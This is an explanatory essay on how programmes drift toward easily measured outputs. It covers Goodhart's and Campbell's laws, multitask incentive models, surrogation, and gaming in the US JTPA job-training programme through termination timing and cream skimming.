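# How evaluation programmes drift toward what is easy to measure

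## What it means for a programme to drift toward measurable outputs

A programme drifts when its activities gradually shift toward what it measures and away from its goal. This can happen in any organisation that must report numerical results to whoever funds or licenses it, such as a job-training scheme, a school, an aid agency, a factory, or a laboratory that tests AI systems. Writers on management have described the pattern since at least the 1950s, and its two best-known statements, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, date from the 1970s.

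A hypothetical charity tutors twelve-year-olds who read badly. A city council funds the tutoring, and under the grant agreement the charity must report only one figure each spring, the number of sessions it delivered. This year the figure is 4,000.

Sessions are an *output*, something a programme produces and can count directly. How well the children read in June is an *outcome*, the later state of the people the programme serves, whatever caused it. The National Audit Office (2013), which audits British government spending, makes the same distinction for a health service, where treating people is an output and better health is an outcome. But children also learn to read from school, from their parents and from getting older, so the June scores cannot show what the tutors achieved. The *impact* is the part of the outcome that the tutors caused, compared with how the same children would have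 read without them. Campbell (1976) begins *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* by admitting that evaluators often cannot tell whether a project had any impact, because so much else was changing at the same time.

The council wants better readers but counts sessions. The session count is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. The council also renews the grant based on this count. The *stakes* are the money, jobs, reputation or permission that depend on a measured result.

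### What can lie behind a rising number

Two years later the charity reports 6,000 sessions, and the council cannot tell from that figure how the charity reached it. The charity may have improved its work by finding more tutors and giving more children the same hour of help. It may have changed what it does by cutting each session from sixty minutes to forty, so that 4,000 hours of tutoring become 6,000 sessions and no child gets more time. It may have changed its clients by filling places with children who live near the school and turn up every week, and by no longer chasing those who miss two sessions in three. Or it may have changed its records by logging a drop-in homework hour as a session and counting two children who share a tutor as two sessions.

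In *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002) retell a case from the British National Health Service, which had agreed that no patient should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation. The average recorded wait fell. But the wait was counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals had postponed those consultations. Patients waited as long as before, but less of their wait was recorded.

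An indicator can also get worse when performance has not. The share of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell over a period when they arrested more offenders and the courts punished more of them. According to researchers cited by van Thiel and Leeuw, crime itself had changed, and the police were catching more people in groups for a single offence. This lowered the number of solved crimes per arrest and made the share of crimes solved a less accurate measure of police performance.

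### Why drift needs no bad faith

The coordinator who shortens the sessions may sincerely think that forty minutes is all a tired twelve-year-old can take in. The manager who drops the weekly calls to parents has three salaries to cover, and the calls are not recorded in the return. Each decision is defensible, but together they move the charity some distance away from teaching children to read. Fraud, by contrast, would mean logging sessions that never took place. An auditor who checks the log against the sign-in sheets will catch invented sessions but find nothing wrong with short ones, which is one reason drift can go on for years.

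Van Thiel and Leeuw separate the deliberate cases, such as the waiting lists, from the unintended ones, such as the Dutch police figures. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) also tries to explain why such systems go wrong "even when people operate with the best of intentions". In *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), the economist Peter Smith called the most common form "tunnel vision", meaning an emphasis on whatever the scheme quantifies at the expense of the rest. Van Thiel and Leeuw report a later survey of 104 British primary head teachers that used Smith's list of side effects. The heads mentioned all but one of them in their own comments, which is evidence that people inside the system recognise the problem, though it cannot establish how large the problem is.

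### Where the idea comes from

Doubts about measuring public work with numbers predate laws such as Goodhart's. In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of evaluating city services, from policing to parks, and concluded that numbers were mostly unsuitable. According to *Holding Accountability to Account*, they reasoned that the services had several purposes, and that weighing these against one another required judgement that counts could not supply.

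V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper, "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", shifted attention from whether measures fit the work to how they affect the people being measured. Martin, an accounting professor, lists the paper's examples in a summary. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and toward the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases and left urgent, difficult ones waiting. Managers pursuing monthly production records neglected repairs. Ridgway examined single measures, sets of several measures, and composites that weight several measures into one score, and found problems with all three.

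He calls quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" but objects to their indiscriminate use, in a passage that Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* reproduces. His most quoted point, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is that staff will probably take even a measure kept purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job. If he is right, the tutoring charity could start to drift before the council tied any money to the count.

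Charles Goodhart came to the subject from monetary policy. At the Bank of England around 1970, he worked on estimates of the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms hold at given levels of income and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship looked quite stable, and that the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, because if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could rely on interest rates alone. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche quotes another Bank economist who also judged that equations of this type fitted past data well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

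The new regime began in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation for it broke down. He attributes much of this to the change of regime itself. Banks now competed for deposits by offering far better rates, so good that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The equation for narrow money still worked. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and almost everywhere the one that failed worst was for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

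Goodhart turned that observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he adds that the line rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis, and that he never expected people to take it seriously.

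### Campbell's two claims

The American psychologist Donald Campbell published his version in December 1976, but he had presented a form of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, before the Sydney conference. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell was probably first.

Campbell's law combines two claims, and Campbell himself wrote of "pessimistic laws". He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He also argued that the indicator becomes more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor, so the law concerns the work being measured as well as the number.

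Campbell's police example contains both. Some American departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers raised the rate by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them, which distorted the statistic but didn't otherwise change their work. Plea bargaining did worse damage, because it led the justice system to hand out the wrong punishments for the sake of the statistic. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell's source, believed that many such confessions were false.

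The work can also go wrong while the number stays accurate. Campbell cites studies of Soviet industry in which a nail factory with a target by weight made the largest nails it could, and one with a target by number made the smallest. The country got unneeded nails and a shortage of useful ones. This is the closest of his examples to the charity with the forty-minute sessions.

Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". In nearly all his cases, including a scandal over coached test answers in Texarkana and a study of employment offices by the sociologist Peter Blau, something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often that happens when a measure has stakes. The closest he comes to a comparison is between Chicago's vote counts and its census figures. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the votes and trusted the census, rightly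 in his opinion. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

Campbell also asked researchers to study the indicators that seemed "relatively immune to distortion", and named the census and the cost-of-living index. The census fits his law because it had so little influence on decisions. The cost-of-living index is harder to explain, because earlier in the same passage Campbell lists it among the indicators that had already become tools for decisions. If it was in regular use and still sound, something in how the statisticians produced it must have protected it from distortion. Campbell did not say what that was. He hoped that using several imperfect indicators together would help, which Ridgway doubted.

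### The popular version

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in Strathern (1997), a paper she adapted from a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo point out in *Goodhart's Law* that her immediate subject was examination performance.

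Strathern's wording is shorter than Goodhart's and claims more. Goodhart was writing about the relationship of money to incomes and interest rates, which could still have collapsed if statisticians had counted the money stock perfectly. Strathern's sentence is about the measure itself and applies to any target. It also omits Goodhart's "tend to", though he dropped it himself when he restated the law in 1997.

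The popular version also leads people to look for cheats, but a regularity can fail without any cheating. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University imagines a government that restricts the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the old link between rings and births disappears. Manheim gives a case in which nobody changes their behaviour. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among the very tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest, so a coach who selects on height alone soon finds that it predicts little.

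The slogan omits Goodhart's further point that officials who set a target want to show they met it, and may ignore manipulation they notice. The council in the example would also like to announce 6,000 sessions.

The weaker, original claim is more useful for studying drift. It allows for a measure that loses only some of its value under pressure, and how much it loses can then be studied case by case.

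### Why programmes choose easy measures

The council had ordinary reasons to ask for sessions, the plainest being cost. Tutors keep a register anyway, so counting sessions is nearly free. A reading test for every child costs money, and estimating impact costs a good deal more because someone must also test similar children who had no tutor. Manheim describes a common temptation, driven partly by cost, to settle for whatever is easy to measure. His example is a manager who counts a programmer's lines of code because judging how well the code performs is harder. The National Audit Office treats the choice as a balance between the ideal information and what is possible, available and affordable.

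Programmes also drift toward outputs because outputs can be measured sooner than outcomes. The charity knows on Friday how many sessions it gave that week, and can act on that on Monday. The benefit of reading well may show only in exams at sixteen, four years after the tutoring, but the council has to defend the grant every spring. Reporting for an annual budget favours things that happen within the year. *Performance Measurement*, a Canadian guide for public managers, assumes that most provincial and local governments have so far reported what they spent, how many staff they had and how many clients they served.

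Session counts also seem easier to compare than reading scores. A council that funds nine charities can put their session counts in one column, but it would need to adjust reading scores for which children each charity took on. Ridley and Simon had already found that they could not tell whether differences between cities came from the effort of the staff or the conditions they worked in. Session counts are not directly comparable either, since one charity's session may be twice as long as another's.

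Counting outputs also lets people avoid arguing about goals. Public policies often have several aims, some of them in conflict, and van Thiel and Leeuw observe that this makes most indicators open to dispute. When van Thiel examined the annual reports of semi-independent public bodies, she found mainly information on inputs and outputs, and hardly any on quality or cost per unit. Van Thiel and Leeuw also cite a study of the Dutch armed forces' logistics command, which found that most of the command's indicators tracked internal management rather than its primary work, probably because those indicators were easier to develop. The command prepared its reports meticulously, but they were little used.

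## Why effort moves to the part of the work that is counted

When a funder pays according to a count, staff have a financial reason to favour the work that is counted. If the tutoring charity's grant depends on the number of sessions, an hour spent tutoring helps to secure next year's salaries, while an hour on the phone to an absent child's parents does not, even if the call does more for the child's reading. Staff are therefore likely to move time or money from uncounted work to counted work, which is called *effort reallocation*.

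The standard economic model of this shift in effort comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, when existing theory implied that employers should tie pay to results far more often. One of their illustrations was a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Earlier models could not represent that objection because they gave the worker only one task, which the worker could do more or less of.

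### One worker, two tasks

In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort between two tasks. Both are valuable to the employer, who can measure only one of them, with some random error. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point of measured output. The worker weighs the bonus against the strain of working, and will do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus because work becomes unpleasant only beyond a certain amount.

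What happens next depends on whether the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention. If they do, each extra hour on one task makes an hour on the other more of a strain. A bonus then increases the measured work and reduces the unmeasured work, which pays no more than before and now costs the worker more. The employer has to set the gain against the loss, and the best bonus works out as

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

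B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. The C terms describe how fast the strain rises within each task (C₁₁ and C₂₂) and across the two (C₁₂). The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes an uncertain income (r).

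Suppose the measure has no error, so that the denominator equals 1, and that extra measured effort is worth 1 and extra unmeasured effort is worth 2. If the tasks do not interact, the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured work. If each extra unit of measured effort displaces a quarter of a unit of unmeasured effort, the best bonus falls to 0.5, and if it displaces half a unit, the best bonus is zero. In that last case, the council would do best to pay no bonus for tutoring sessions, even if its register recorded them perfectly.

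The result is stronger when the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is split between tasks. On a fixed wage, the worker will put in a comfortable amount of effort and divide it as the employer asks. Any bonus on one task, however small, gives the worker a reason to put all of it into that task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without any of these, the best contract has no bonus for speed, even when the builder is indifferent to risk. A bonus would make the builder attend only to speed, and a penalty on speed would make the builder neglect the schedule and work less overall.

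An employer who cannot reward a task directly can still encourage it by reducing the reward for the task that competes with it. The employer can also divide the work, and the theory recommends giving one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weak incentives. The charity could employ one person to run sessions and another to deal with families, if the two jobs can be separated.

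### A team with forty hours

In an invented example, the charity's team has 40 hours a week. It spends h₁ hours giving sessions and h₂ hours planning lessons and finding out why children are absent. The true value of the week's work is 2√h₁ + 4√h₂, where the square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The council counts only the first term, 2√h₁.

Without a reward, a team that cares about the children divides its hours so that the last hour on each task adds the same value. It spends 8 hours on sessions and 32 on the rest, for a total value of 28.3. If the council offers a reward that adds 6√h₁ to whatever the team is trying to maximise, the team maximises 8√h₁ + 4√h₂ instead, and spends 32 hours on sessions and 8 on the rest.

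| What the team maximises | Hours on sessions | Hours on the rest | Counted output | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value alone | 8 | 32 | 5.7 | 28.3 |
| True value plus 2√h₁ | 20 | 20 | 8.9 | 26.8 |
| True value plus 6√h₁ | 32 | 8 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Counted output alone | 40 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

With the larger reward, counted output doubles from 5.7 to 11.3, while true value, which the council does not see, falls by 20%. The reward could in principle make up the loss by also making the team work longer, but if the team kept dividing its time in the same way, it would have to work 62.5 hours a week, over 50% more than before, to bring true value back to 28.3.

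The smaller reward does much less harm. It raises the count by 58% and lowers true value by only 5%, because when time is divided close to the best way, moving an hour from one task to the other changes true value very little. The damage grows faster than the reward, which is one argument for weaker stakes. But this argument holds only if the team still wants the children to read. A team that cares only about the count stops doing the uncounted work altogether, and true value falls by more than half.

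### What employers do

Pay contracts fit the theory reasonably well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics firms, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent agents in others. The best predictor of in-house selling was how hard the firm found it to measure one person's sales. In fast food, franchised and company-owned restaurants are nearly identical, but a franchise holder pays the parent company at most 10% of sales in royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, the franchise holder also owns the future value of the business, and so has a reason not to run it down to increase this month's takings. The salaried manager has no such reason, so a strong bonus would risk encouraging the manager to run the business down.

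*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car dealership managers, using data on how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each performance measure was. Firms seemed to base the main bonus on the best available measure and to add others to balance the incentives it created.

All of this evidence is about the contracts employers choose. It suggests that employers worry about effort reallocation, but it can't show how much effort would move if they stopped worrying. Other explanations are possible. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that deadline bonuses may be rare in home renovation because owners keep changing the plans.

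### Distortion as an angle

The forty-hour example assumes a particular formula for value. The economist George Baker offers a more general way to grade a measure. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally falls short of the ideal, even for a worker who does not mind risk. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) then described measures by their risk, which concerns the noise in the measure, and their *distortion*, which is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what serves the goal.

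Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple model in which a worker chooses two efforts, e = (e₁, e₂). The true value of the work is f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂, where f lists how much each unit of effort adds to the goal. The measure is g·e, where g lists how much each unit adds to the measure. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by |e|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts.

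If the employer pays b for each point of the measure, the worker's best choice of effort is e = bg. The surplus, which is true value minus the cost of effort, is then b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. It is largest when b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). A measure identical to the goal would give |f|²/2. The ratio of the first surplus to the second is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. Baker used the cosine as his index. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it, so that the index equals the share of the possible surplus that the employer and worker can achieve with the measure.

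If f = (1, 2) and g = (1, 0), the second kind of effort is worth twice as much as the first but is not measured at all, and the angle between f and g is about 63 degrees. With an undistorted measure, the worker would choose efforts of 1 and 2, producing a value of 5 at a cost of 2.5, for a surplus of 2.5. With the distorted measure, the best bonus is 1, and the worker chooses efforts of 1 and 0. This produces a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5, which is one fifth of the surplus with the undistorted measure.

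Paying more does not help, because a larger bonus makes the worker try harder but only the measure determines which tasks the effort goes to. A bonus of 2 produces a value of 2 at a cost of 2, which leaves no surplus, and any higher bonus leaves the two sides jointly worse off than if they had done nothing. Changing the units of the measure makes no difference either, since the employer can adjust the bonus to match.

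A measure can also be distorted because it includes too much. If f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the second effort raises the measure but adds no value, and half the surplus disappears. Raising a measure by actions that do not serve the goal is *gaming*. Gibbons describes how the American retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics could earn more by doing more necessary repairs or by talking customers into unnecessary ones. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992, after California officials prepared to close its repair shops across the state.

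Noise reduces the surplus further if the worker dislikes risk. In Budde's decomposition, the share of the surplus that remains is cos²θ multiplied by 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²), with r and σ² as before. If rσ² is 1, the share in the example falls from one fifth to one tenth.

Gibbons warns that this cost formula assumes the two efforts do not compete for the worker's attention. In the example, the worker ignores the second task with or without the bonus, so a better measure would have produced the missing four fifths, but no existing good work has been lost. Explaining why a programme gets worse at something it used to do well requires the competition for time in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

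### Why a good track record can mislead

Organisations often choose a measure that has moved closely with their goal in past data. In Baker's framework this can be a serious mistake. Before pay depends on the measure, workers may all be making much the same effort, so the measure and the true value of their work vary mainly with luck. If the same luck affects both, they will be highly correlated, even if nothing a worker could do to raise the measure would add value.

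Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and the company's share price. The two can be closely correlated because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. But earnings reflect only what managers do for the short run, while the share price also reflects what they do for the long run. Managers who are paid on earnings therefore have a reason to neglect the long run, even if the two measures were closely correlated in the past. It can also be a mistake to reject a measure because it correlates weakly with the goal, since random events may weaken the correlation even when the measure rewards the right actions.

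Past data are also a poor guide because they contain few examples of the behaviour that a reward would encourage. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, discuss client satisfaction as a measure of sales staff, which may be quite informative as long as nobody's pay depends on it. Once pay does, staff gain a reason to please clients by selling too cheaply or giving products away. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions. The pupils ask more questions, and the extra ones disrupt the lesson.

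The count of tutoring sessions could fail as a measure in the same way. Suppose that, across nine charities, those that gave more sessions also had better readers, because well-run charities managed both. The council would reasonably conclude that a high count is a sign of a well-run charity. If it then pays for sessions and the charities shorten them to fit in more, the count stops being a reliable sign. Goodhart's equation for the demand for money also fitted the data well until the Bank of England relied on it.

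A measure's correlation with the goal may also fall by chance. Organisations may adopt a measure just when the correlation happens to be unusually high, and it will probably be lower afterwards even if nobody changes how they work. Sloof and van Praag point out that economists who look for distortion by comparing the correlation before and after rewards begin have to rule this out.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

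So far the staff have known that sessions are not the same as reading, and have chased sessions because they are rewarded for them. Accounting researchers have found that people can also lose sight of the distinction. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) named this *surrogation*, in which managers act as though the measure were the thing it stands for. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes a car company that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. Its managers may come to think that innovation means adding features, and neglect other kinds of innovation.

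Choi and colleagues predicted that surrogation would be more common among managers paid on a single measure of a strategic aim than among managers paid on several measures of the same aim. They based this on attribute substitution, a theory from psychology that people faced with a hard question, such as "is our strategy working?", tend to answer an easier one instead, such as "did the score go up?" They found this difference in two experiments. Perhaps having several imperfect measures makes it harder for managers to forget that none of them is the aim itself.

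Those experiments concerned pay. A later paper, *Surrogation*, found that managers treated a measure as the goal even when no pay depended on it, which fits Ridgway's warning about measures kept purely for information. It also found support for the idea that doing so takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. Removing a bonus would therefore remove the financial reason to chase the count but might leave the habit of treating the number of sessions as the goal.

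Other experiments have looked for ways to reduce the effect. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who helped select the strategy surrogated less. The experiment that UNSW BusinessThink describes found that a flexible measurement system could also reduce surrogation. These results are compatible with the original finding but extend it rather than repeat it, and a direct replication of the 2012 experiments is hard to find. Experiments are also very short compared with years of filing the same return, so it remains unclear how strong surrogation is in a working organisation.

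### Where the models break down

The models are least reliable when staff care a great deal about the goal. In the forty-hour example, the team gave the children's reading the same weight as the council did. Suppose the team gave it ten times that weight and the council offered the same large reward. The team would spend about 12 hours on sessions and 28 on the rest. True value would fall by less than 1%, while the count would still rise by more than a fifth. The council could therefore give a committed team strong incentives on the counted task with almost no loss to the children.

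Two recent theoretical papers apply this idea to hiring. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) argues that firms do best to appoint managers whose preferences lean toward whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then strongly reward the results it measures well and rely on the manager's convictions to protect the rest. Chaigneau suggests that this is why some companies with environmental and social commitments hire chief executives who share those commitments but tie little of their pay to meeting them. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) similarly concludes that a manager biased toward the worse-measured activity may be better for investors than one who shares their preferences exactly. The argument works only if employers can tell at the interview which candidates really care about the work that is measured badly.

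The predictions can also reverse when the tasks help each other. A tutor who gives more sessions, for example, may get to know the children better and find the calls to their parents easier. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured one. With the earlier values of 1 and 2, if each extra unit of measured effort brings half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best bonus is 2 rather than zero. Whether tasks compete or help each other depends on the job and cannot be worked out from the theory alone.

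Baker's index also gives the wrong answer in this case, because the angle between a measure and the goal matters only through the effort that people end up making. Budde gives an example where only the first effort has any value and the measure responds equally to both. The index puts the surviving share of the surplus at one half. But each effort makes the other easier, so even an ideal worker would put something into the second task. Once the costs reflect this, the best achievable surplus is 1/4 out of a possible 1/3, so the surviving share is three quarters. Budde also compares this measure with an undistorted one that has half the error variance. If the worker dislikes risk enough, the employer does better with the distorted measure.

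Some jobs have little uncounted work to neglect. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a firm that fitted car windscreens, where output rose after it replaced salaries with pay per piece. Gibbons adds that few jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor.

These models also assume that the employer knows what the unmeasured work is worth and sets the bonus accordingly, possibly at zero. A council that has never measured reading does not know this, and can easily set the reward too high. Because the models compare a settled state without the reward to a settled state with it, they predict where effort ends up, but not whether it takes a month or ten years to get there.

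These models also let the worker respond only by changing the amount and direction of effort. Pay rises in a straight line with the measure, whereas many programmes have to reach a fixed target by a fixed date. Gibbons notes that a worker who has reached such a target has no reason to do more until the next period begins. The worker in these models also cannot choose whom to serve, whereas the tutoring charity and most other programmes that deal with people can.

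## Job training: choosing clients and timing reports

Public employment offices can usually decide whom to help first and when to record a case as finished. Peter Blau, the sociologist whom Campbell cited, described one such office in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). Staff there hurried through interviews when managers rated them by the number they held. When managers rated them by job placements, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

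Placements are closer than interviews to what an employment office is for, but counting them caused a different kind of drift. It affected which clients staff spent time on, whereas counting interviews had affected how they treated each one. Blau's description of one office cannot show how much the unemployed lost as a result. A later US experiment on a programme that rewarded placements provides better evidence.

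### How JTPA rewarded its centres

Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 1982. More than 600 local centres then offered poor and hard-to-employ people classroom training, subsidised training at private firms, or help looking for work. The centres had wide choice over whom to admit, because the money covered less than 3% of eligible people a year, according to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). Under the act, training was supposed to go to people who could benefit from it and who needed it most. In an earlier paper with the same title, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) point out that these may be different people.

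The Department of Labor had to measure how much the centres raised trainees' earnings and employment. Measuring this directly was too slow and expensive for routine use. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that an experiment in 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department therefore chose outcomes it could collect quickly. For adults, the main ones were the share of trainees employed on the day they officially left the programme (called "termination" under JTPA) and the average hourly wage of those employed. From 1988, states could also use employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks after termination.

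All of these measures were averages over the people who left during the year. A centre therefore earned nothing extra for training more people, and each trainee who left without a job lowered its employment rate.

The department also set a target, or standard, for each measure. It supplied a formula that lowered the target for centres with high local unemployment or more disadvantaged trainees. States could adopt the formula or change it within limits. The formula did not remove every advantage in picking easy clients, because it left out important facts such as trainees' employment histories, partly to spare centres from collecting more data. A centre could still improve its score by choosing the applicants with the best work records among those the formula treated as alike.

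Each state set aside about 6% of its JTPA money, mostly for awards. A centre that met enough standards qualified for an award, and each state had its own rule for basing the amount on how far the centre's results exceeded the standards. In 1987 the average award was about $120,000, or 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was more than half of a centre's budget. Centres had to spend at least 70% of an award on training. They could spend the rest on staff pay, though Heckman and colleagues' book reports little sign of large bonuses. Managers had other reasons to want the awards, since a bigger budget let them help more people and local politicians liked to cite the awards as evidence of success.

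### Choosing the day a trainee leaves

JTPA training had no fixed last day, unlike a school course. A trainee might take a class, get help with a job search, and then return for another class. Centres therefore needed some freedom to decide when a case was over, which also let them decide when to measure their own results.

The problem was already visible under JTPA's predecessor, which tried out similar measures without attaching money to them. Centres kept some people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them. Unemployed trainees did not lower a centre's employment rate until they officially left. Ridgway had warned that drift could begin even with no money at stake.

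Under JTPA, the department required centres to terminate anyone who had received no training services for 90 days. According to Courty and Marschke, centres on average immediately terminated trainees who had a job at the end of training, because they might lose the job if the centre waited. Centres kept the others enrolled and terminated them as soon as they found work or, if they found none, when the 90 days ran out. If centres had had to terminate everyone on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

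Some of this could have been good practice, because a centre might reasonably keep helping someone until they found work. The timing at the end of the financial year is harder to explain that way. Awards depended on the year's results, and each June a centre usually had some unemployed trainees who had finished training but whose 90 days were not up. It could end their enrolment then or carry them into the next year's figures. Suppose the standard is 64%, 300 people have already left, and 20 unemployed trainees are still enrolled.

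| Centre's position | Employed leavers so far | Employment rate | Rate if it terminates the 20 now | Better choice for awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the standard | 225 of 300 | 75% | 70% | Terminate them now |
| Just above the standard | 195 of 300 | 65% | 61% | Wait until next year |
| Far below the standard | 150 of 300 | 50% | 47% | Terminate them now |

The first centre keeps its award whether or not it reports its failures now, and reporting them now keeps them out of next year's results. The third has already lost its award, so another 20 failures make no difference to it. Only the second has a reason to wait. Centres behaved roughly this way, terminating unemployed trainees sooner at the end of a year in which they were doing either very well or very badly.

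Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, asked whether centres' timing of reports affected only the records or also harmed the training. They concluded that it took resources from productive work and harmed the programme's true goal. The centres that did this most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Their explanation is that staff had to keep checking who had found work, which left less time for training. This is plausible, but a comparison between centres can't rule out that badly run ones both trained people poorly and focused more on their figures.

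### Moving the measurement three months later

In 1990 the department began replacing the termination measures with the ones taken at 13 weeks. It also dropped a measure of cost per job, because officials had come to believe that it discouraged longer training. The companies that sold classroom courses had lobbied for that change. The department hoped that centres would now try to place people in jobs that lasted.

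In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed staff at the 16 centres from the experiment. Three centres declined to take part, and 11 administrators answered the questions about follow-up. Nine reported that case managers had begun tracking former trainees until the end of the 13 weeks. One centre telephoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and offered counselling and another placement to anyone out of work. Others paid for childcare, transport or work clothes, and some urged employers to be patient with a new worker, but the help stopped after the thirteenth week.

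Some of this extra help probably did people good. A worker who gets through the first three months with their bus fare paid may keep the job for years. But as Courty and Marschke observe, the new measure may only have moved the centres' attention from the day of termination to a day three months later. The survey relied on managers' memories and cannot show whether the extra help had lasting effects. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random day within a long period, so that centres could not prepare for the date.

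### Choosing trainees who will score well

*Cream skimming* means choosing clients who will score well rather than those who would gain most. If Y₁ is what a person would earn with training and Y₀ is what they would earn without it, the impact of training on that person is Δ = Y₁ − Y₀. JTPA rewarded centres for a high Y₁, whether or not training had raised it.

Suppose one applicant would earn $9.00 an hour without training and $9.50 with it, while another would earn $5.00 without it and $7.00 with it. A centre with one place left would score higher on its wage measure by taking the first applicant, but training would raise the second applicant's wage by four times as much. A person who already has a good job is an even safer choice. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, Courty and Marschke found that between a quarter and a third had a job when they started training. Many of them still had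 that job when training ended, and each was counted as employed on leaving.

It is harder to establish whether centres deliberately chose applicants who were likely to find work. Researchers cannot just compare trainees with everyone who was eligible, because many eligible people had steady low-paid jobs and never applied. One of several studies reviewed by Heckman and colleagues used Tennessee data to estimate that the placement rate would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had taken part at random. Some of that gap is due to who applied rather than whom the centres accepted.

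A second study used detailed data from four centres to separate the steps between eligibility and enrolment. Many people with little schooling had never heard of JTPA, and selection by staff had little to do with that. But at the last step, where staff had the most influence, people were less likely to enrol if they were black, had not finished high school, came from poorer families or had not worked recently, which looks more like skimming.

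In Corpus Christi, Texas, however, caseworkers favoured applicants with low predicted earnings, even though this hurt the centre's results. The researchers thought the caseworkers preferred to help those in most need. Staff who care about their clients can evidently resist an incentive to choose others, as the models of committed workers predict. Evidence from one centre cannot show how common this was.

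### What the JTPA experiment found

Whether cream skimming wastes money depends on how the gain from training, Δ, varies with Y₁. If training adds the same amount to everyone's earnings, a centre that takes only the strongest applicants produces as much total benefit as one that takes the weakest, though people may still object that choosing the strongest is unfair. Cream skimming makes the programme more efficient if strong applicants gain more than weak ones, and less efficient if they gain less.

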